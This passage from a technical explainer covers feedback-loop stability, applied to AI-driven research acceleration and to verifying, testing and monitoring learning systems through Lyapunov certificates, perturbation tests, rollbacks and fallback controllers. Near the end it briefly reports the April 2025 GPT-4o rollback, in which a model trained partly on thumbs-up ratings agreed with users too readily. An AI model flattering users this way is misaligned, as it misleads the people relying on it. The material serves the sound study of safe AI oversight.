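Even a true doubling does not show that the loop has passed the threshold. AI companies keep adding people and computers, and feedback amplifies the effect of that growth. If these outside inputs grow at a steady rate and the three-part product p stays below one, the growth rate of A settles at 1/(1 − p) times the rate without feedback, the same amplification as in a replacing loop. This calculation ignores growth in training compute. For p = 0.56 the factor is 2.3, so a lasting doubling is possible well below the threshold. Above the threshold, growth would keep accelerating even if the company stopped adding staff and computers.

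Informal polls of Anthropic's staff suggest that the return may have risen since the 9% estimate. Users of the most capable internal model said that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. If research effort also doubled, the return between the two models would exceed the 15% threshold unless the newer one scored more than 4.5 index points higher. But METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because respondents gave them little thought and faster individual work does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

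Research could conceivably accelerate much more if AI can replace researchers instead of assisting them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson among those whose historical estimates put the direct effect of A alone below the threshold. Davidson is concerned about what happens after AI adds a stronger path. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he points out that only a few dozen top human researchers may drive the biggest innovations, whereas a company could run thousands or millions of copies of an equally good AI. His estimates include a possible thousandfold increase in capabilities within a year. If that means algorithmic efficiency, it would equal more than six years of progress at the historical rate. The copies would still have to share a limited supply of computing power for their experiments.

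The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argues that the loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. The 9% estimate implies a factor of only about 1.8. That estimate uses Anthropic's figure of a fourfold productivity gain, which could explain most of the difference. With a gain of 1.4 times, the low end of METR's survey of technical workers, the same calculation gives a return of 2% per point and a factor of about 7. Naam still expects very rapid progress and acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

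Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a related objection, that adding more agents and computing to a problem produces more repetition and waste. Progress would then stay closer to linear than exponential even as models became central to AI research. The NanoGPT result fits this view, but METR's doubling fits it only if something other than feedback caused the doubling.

Most of the missing evidence on how strongly AI capability increases research effort is inside the companies. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found no systematic reporting of how much computing power laboratories give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI-generated ideas. Without these figures, outsiders have to infer the effect from surveys and counts of code.

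## Checking stability by proof, by test and in operation

An engineer checking whether a self-learning system is stable usually starts with calculations on a model of the loop, then tests a copy of the system by disturbing it, and finally monitors the system in use. A proof covers every disturbance in a stated range but applies only to the model. A test uses the real software but covers only the disturbances the testers try. Monitoring covers what happens in use, but the warning may come too late.

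### Linearisation and the region of attraction

*Linearisation* replaces the update rule near an equilibrium with its slope there. The map

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + x(t)²

has slope 0.5 + 2x and equilibria at 0 and 0.5. The multipliers are 0.5 and 1.5, so the first equilibrium is stable and the second is not. From x = 0.4 the state runs 0.36, 0.31, 0.25, 0.19 and settles at 0. From x = 0.6 it runs 0.66, 0.77, 0.97, 1.42 and diverges. The multiplier at 0 gives no hint of this boundary. If a multiplier is exactly 1, linearisation doesn't even settle what happens nearby, since x − x³ settles from small deviations and x + x³ diverges.

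The *region of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the system converges to the equilibrium. Here each step multiplies x by 0.5 + x, and the region around the equilibrium at 0 runs from −1 to 0.5. In larger systems, engineers use a Lyapunov function V to find part of the region. If V = |x| in this example, V falls from any nonzero x between −1.5 and 0.5. Yet a start at −1.2 leads to 0.84, which is outside that range, so V then rises and the state moves to 1.13 and 1.83.

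To avoid this mistake, the engineer looks for a level c such that V falls at every state where V is below c, except at the equilibrium. A path that starts where V is below c then stays where V is below c. In this example c is 0.5, which certifies the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, two-thirds of the true region.

### Stable systems that first grow

Eigenvalues can hide a large temporary growth. Consider

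x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + 5y(t),
y(t+1) = 0.9y(t).

Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so every disturbance eventually dies out. But a disturbance of 1 in y raises x to 5 after one cycle and to a peak of 19.4 after nine, and x stays above 1 until cycle 55. *Transient Amplification in Cascaded Gradient Methods* (2026) notes that such peaks are typical of cascades, in which one stable part drives another.

The growth can become permanent in a nonlinear system. Suppose we add an x² term to the first equation. When y is zero, x now settles from any starting value between 0 and 0.1. But a disturbance of only 0.01 in y pushes x past 0.1, and the system diverges.

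For a small system, the engineer can find the peak by multiplying the matrix by itself repeatedly and recording the largest result. The Kreiss matrix theorem, which *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* (2026) applies to network training, bounds the peak without this iteration. The peak is at least a constant computed from the matrix, and at most that constant times 2.72 times the number of variables. Here the constant is about 12.5 and there are two variables, so the peak is between about 12.5 and 68. With a million variables, the upper bound would be 2.7 million times the lower bound.

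Momentum can cause transient growth in training. In an example from *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026), the largest eigenvalue has size 0.949, but one step can enlarge a deviation 5.1 times, and deviations can exceed their starting size for about 30 steps. Plain gradient descent on the same loss shows no such growth. If only the weight is displaced, it never moves further from the minimum than where it started. The growth is in the stored velocity, and its size depends on the units. An engineer should therefore choose units in which equal numbers represent roughly equal harm.

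### When only bounds are known

Sometimes an engineer knows only the gain of each part of a loop, which is the largest possible ratio of output size to input size over all input signals. The *small-gain condition*, which the control theorist George Zames published in general form in the 1960s, guarantees that a loop of two parts is stable if each part is stable alone and the product of their gains is below one. The retraining condition ε < γ/β was a small-gain condition for the loop between a model and its data.

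Suppose that x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t), where w comes from an unmodelled part of the system. Starting from x = 0, a steady w of 1 raises x towards 2, and no w of size 1 or less can push it further, so the gain from w to x is 2. If the unmodelled part has a gain of at most 0.3, the product of the two gains is at most 0.6. Because this is below 1, the loop is stable, whatever the sign or delay of w. Some stable loops fail this test. If w(t) = −0.6x(t), the product is 1.2, but x(t+1) = −0.1x(t), so x still shrinks to zero.

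An accumulating loop with no correction has no finite gain, because a constant input makes its state grow without limit. The engineer has to include the loop's negative feedback before applying the condition.

The same calculation shows how fragile the cascade is, which its two eigenvalues of 0.9 don't reveal. A steady input of 1 to y raises y to 10, and this raises x to 500. A return path from x to y with a gain of 1/500 brings the product of the gains to one. In this case the limit is exact, because any stronger positive return path makes the system unstable.

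### Replacing a noisy rule with a differential equation

Most learning rules are noisy because they use random samples. The *ODE method* (for "ordinary differential equation") studies their average motion. Chen and Maguluri (2026), in *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms*, describe it for rules that move the state x a fraction α of the way towards a noisy target. If F(x) is the average target, the corresponding equation is

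dx/dt = F(x) − x.

If this equation has one equilibrium that attracts every starting point, the learner converges to it with probability one, provided that the noise is well behaved and α shrinks at a suitable rate. The values of α must usually sum to infinity, and their squares to a finite number. Setting α = 1/k, where k counts the updates, meets both conditions. With α = 1/k², the values sum to only about 1.64, so the learner may stop before it reaches the equilibrium.

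For the two-state value learner, the equation is dθ/dt = (1.02p − 0.04)θ. The coefficient of θ changes sign at p ≈ 0.04, as the loop gain did.

The method assumes small steps, so it can't detect overcorrection. If the average target is a fixed number m, the equation dx/dt = m − x is stable, but the actual learner multiplies its average error by 1 − α at each step and diverges when α stays above 2. The method also doesn't show how fast the learner converges, and with a constant α the learner never fully settles. Chen and Maguluri prove an upper bound on the mean squared error whose lasting part is proportional to α. With noise of variance 1 around a fixed target, the mean squared error levels off at α/(2 − α), which is 0.053 for α = 0.1 and 0.005 for α = 0.01.

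Such proofs include a separate step showing that the state stays bounded. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2024) extends a standard theorem for this step to noise in which each value depends on the one before. Reinforcement learning needs this extension because an agent's successive experiences are related.

### Certificates for learned controllers

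Researchers can train a neural network to serve as a Lyapunov function V for a neural-network controller. A search program looks for states where V does not decrease, and training continues on those counterexamples. A verifier must then prove that none remain in the region, because even a dense sample can miss one.

*Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tried this on systems of increasing size. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) instead certified contraction, meaning that neighbouring paths approach each other. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) focused on enlarging the certified region of small systems. All three papers used known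 equations for the plant.

| Work | Simulated plant | State variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledesma Martin and Pauli | pendulum, path-following vehicle | 2 | proof that V falls, except very near the equilibrium |
| Li and colleagues | pendulum and three others | 2 | proof that paths reach a small set around the equilibrium |
| Li and colleagues | pole balanced on a cart | 4 | the same, after 21 hours of verification |
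| Li and colleagues | quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | proof that paths cannot leave one set, after 58 hours |
| Harapanahalli and colleagues | quadrotor in three dimensions | 10 | proof of contraction within a region |
| Li and colleagues | quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | no proof, but over a million sampled paths converged |

In the 12-variable case, longer searches often still found states where V did not fall, so the million successful paths did not prove that the Lyapunov condition held. The 10-variable result took only about 11 minutes of training, but it does not prove that the quadrotor stays in the certified region or keeps its control inputs within their limits. Some simulated paths left the region, though they later returned.

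A neural Lyapunov function is not always better than a simple quadratic one. For the pendulum, Ledesma Martin and Pauli's best neural design certified an area that was on average 2.5 times as large as the quadratic function's. For the path-following vehicle, the quadratic function's area was 2.3 times as large as the best neural design's.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) verifies the exact smooth equations by dividing the state space into pieces on which V is linear. It also proves that checking such a V is co-NP-complete, so all known algorithms take a very long time in the worst cases.

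In *LLM2Cert* (Cao, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes certificates, and automatic solvers and the proof assistant Lean check them. The system produced verified certificates for 81 of 105 stability and safety problems. If the checkers work correctly, they reject any false certificate, so a bad proposal only wastes time. The checks also cover the region immediately around the equilibrium, which many earlier methods left out.

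A stability proof may be of little use if it is about the wrong plant. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the plant is a small neural network trained to imitate a quadrotor. A certificate for that network doesn't apply to the real quadrotor unless someone also bounds the difference between the two. According to *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026), Zhou and colleagues supplied such a bound for a learned plant model by limiting how quickly the functions involved can change.

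*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) allows for bounded disturbances, which weakens the conclusion. If x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + w(t) and the disturbance w can be as large as 0.1 in either direction, V = |x| is guaranteed to fall only when |x| exceeds 0.2. The proof then shows that x approaches the range from −0.2 to 0.2, but not that it reaches zero.

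*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller for a simulated iron ball held up by a magnet. V also decreases outside the certified set, which the paper takes as a sign that the true region of attraction is larger. The region may be larger, but a decrease in V is not enough to show it, as the start at −1.2 in the earlier map demonstrates.

All the controllers certified in these studies have fixed weights. If a controller keeps learning, the engineer has to verify each new version or prove in advance that every version it can reach is safe, as Lyapunov proofs in adaptive control do for simpler plants.

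### Disturbing a copy

In a perturbation test, the tester runs two copies of the system with the same inputs and random numbers, disturbs one, and records the difference between them after each cycle. If the differences are 1, 0.82, 0.66 and 0.55, the successive ratios are 0.82, 0.80 and 0.83. The average multiplier per cycle is the cube root of 0.55, or about 0.82.

Measurement errors can bias this estimate in either direction. If the true multiplier is 0.5 but every reading is 0.1 too high, the readings run 1.1, 0.6, 0.35, 0.225, 0.163 and 0.131, and the ratio of each reading to the previous one rises from 0.55 to 0.81. Random noise can make an unstable loop look stable. If a tester applies many random disturbances with a standard deviation of 1 and measures them with an error of 0.5, a standard regression of the later readings on the earlier ones underestimates the multiplier by a fifth.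 A true value of 1.1 then appears as 0.88. Using the known size of each applied disturbance instead of its noisy reading removes this bias.

Short tests can't detect a slow runaway. Two equal deviations, one multiplied by 0.99 each cycle and the other by 1.01, differ by a factor of two only after about 35 cycles. Short tests can also raise false alarms. In the cascade above, a disturbance in y makes x grow for nine cycles, although the system is stable. A disturbance in x alone shrinks by 10% every cycle, so it doesn't reveal this growth. The tester therefore has to disturb several variables, separately and together, and follow each test well past any early peak.

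The result of a stability test also depends on the size and sign of the disturbance. In the map 0.5x + x², the first step multiplies a disturbance of 0.01 by 0.51, one of 0.4 by 0.9, one of 0.6 by 1.1, and one of −0.4 by 0.1. Testing only small disturbances, or only negative ones, would miss the boundary at 0.5, above which disturbances grow.

If the learner changes its own gain during the test, an average can hide the change. Ratios of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 have a geometric mean of about 0.89, but by the last cycle the deviation is growing. The tester should plot each ratio, then repeat the test with learning frozen to separate the inner loop from the learning loop.

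A copy also omits any feedback that runs through people, so a bank, for example, still needs a small randomised trial to measure how its borrowers respond.

### Warning signs in operation

As a multiplier approaches 1, the system takes longer to recover from each disturbance. Removing half of a deviation takes 1 cycle at a multiplier of 0.5, 6.6 cycles at 0.9 and 69 at 0.99. An operator can estimate the multiplier without deliberately disturbing the system. *Prospects for acoustically monitoring ecosystem tipping points* (2025) shows that, for a simple system near equilibrium under small independent disturbances, the correlation between successive deviations equals the multiplier. The variance of the deviations also rises with the multiplier, from 1.3 times that of the disturbances at 0.5 to 50 times at 0.99.

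The theory behind critical slowing down is sound, but its record as a warning signal is mixed in ecology, where researchers have studied it extensively. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports that such indicators often fail to forecast reliably. Changing, correlated noise can raise both variance and correlation even in a linear system. In honey bee colonies, slower recovery of hive temperature gave no usable warning of collapse, according to the title of *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026).

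The absence of a warning signal does not mean the loop is safe, either. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows that measurements dominated by stable directions can hide a direction that is becoming unstable. A single large disturbance can also push the state past the stability boundary of the map 0.5x + x² without changing the multiplier at zero.

*Alternating errors* suggest that a multiplier is negative, and if the alternations fade slowly, it is probably close to −1. Networks at the edge of stability oscillate this way but usually go on training successfully, so the oscillations are a more reliable sign that a loop is near its limit than that it is about to fail. Delay lengthens the period of the oscillation, so an operator who looks only for errors that change sign every cycle would miss it.

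*Rising update size* follows from a growing deviation in an accumulating loop, where each update is L times the deviation. It does not always lead to failure, since many of the inflated value estimates in the Atari experiments later recovered. Operators should record update size before clipping, because clipping makes a runaway gradient look the same as a merely large one.

*Falling diversity* preceded or accompanied failure in models trained on their own output, and in the model that learned to give the same answer to every question. Diversity also falls when a model correctly becomes more certain. Testing the model on questions with known answers can distinguish the two cases, provided that it never trains on those questions.

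### Limits, rollback and a fixed fallback

A limit on deviation has to leave time to respond. Suppose that a fixed fallback controller can recover from any deviation up to 10, a failing learner can increase the deviation by at most 30% per cycle, and detection and switching take three cycles. The limit must then be below 10/1.3³, or about 4.6. The value of 10 should come from a certified region or from tests of the fallback under the conditions in which it will take over.

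A *rollback point* is a saved state the operator can return to. It must date from before the fault began, not just before it was discovered. An error that grows by 10% per cycle takes about 24 cycles to become ten times as large, so a system that keeps only its last ten versions might have no good one left. The operator must also save stored notes, running averages and training data, because if only the old weights were restored, the contaminated data would cause the same fault again.

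Chowdhery and colleagues reported in 2022 that the training loss of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter language model, spiked about 20 times despite gradient clipping. They restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches of data, and the spike did not recur at that point. When they trained on the same batches from a different checkpoint, no spike appeared. The cause was therefore a combination of the data and the model's state, so checking the data alone would probably have missed it.

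Developers can also roll back a model after release. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days because the updated model agreed with users too readily. OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training. Automated evaluations and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

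Rolling back a model doesn't undo its effects on people or on data collected elsewhere. It also leaves the loop gain unchanged, so if the operator restarts the same learner with the same inputs, the fault will probably return.

A *fallback controller* is a non-learning controller that takes over from the learning one. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes a design in which a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, well-tested one takes over before the system leaves the region from which it can recover. His practical example is the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws based on those of the older 747. In NASA's Space Launch System, the conventional controller beneath the adaptive layer plays a similar role.

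The fallback should not depend on the sensor or estimate that caused the switch, and it needs enough control authority to work. If the fallback is manual, the operator also needs a clear signal to switch to it, which the pilot of the X-15-3 did not have.

Switching can create a new loop. If the fallback takes over at a deviation of 4.6 and returns control at 4.5, the system may alternate endlessly between the two controllers. Alternating between two controllers that are each stable can even make the system diverge, as it did with the two memory erasures. To reduce this risk, the fallback can return control only after a minimum time and once the deviation is below a much smaller value, such as 1. The learner should stay frozen until someone has found the fault, because otherwise it may learn from results that came from the fallback rather than its own actions.
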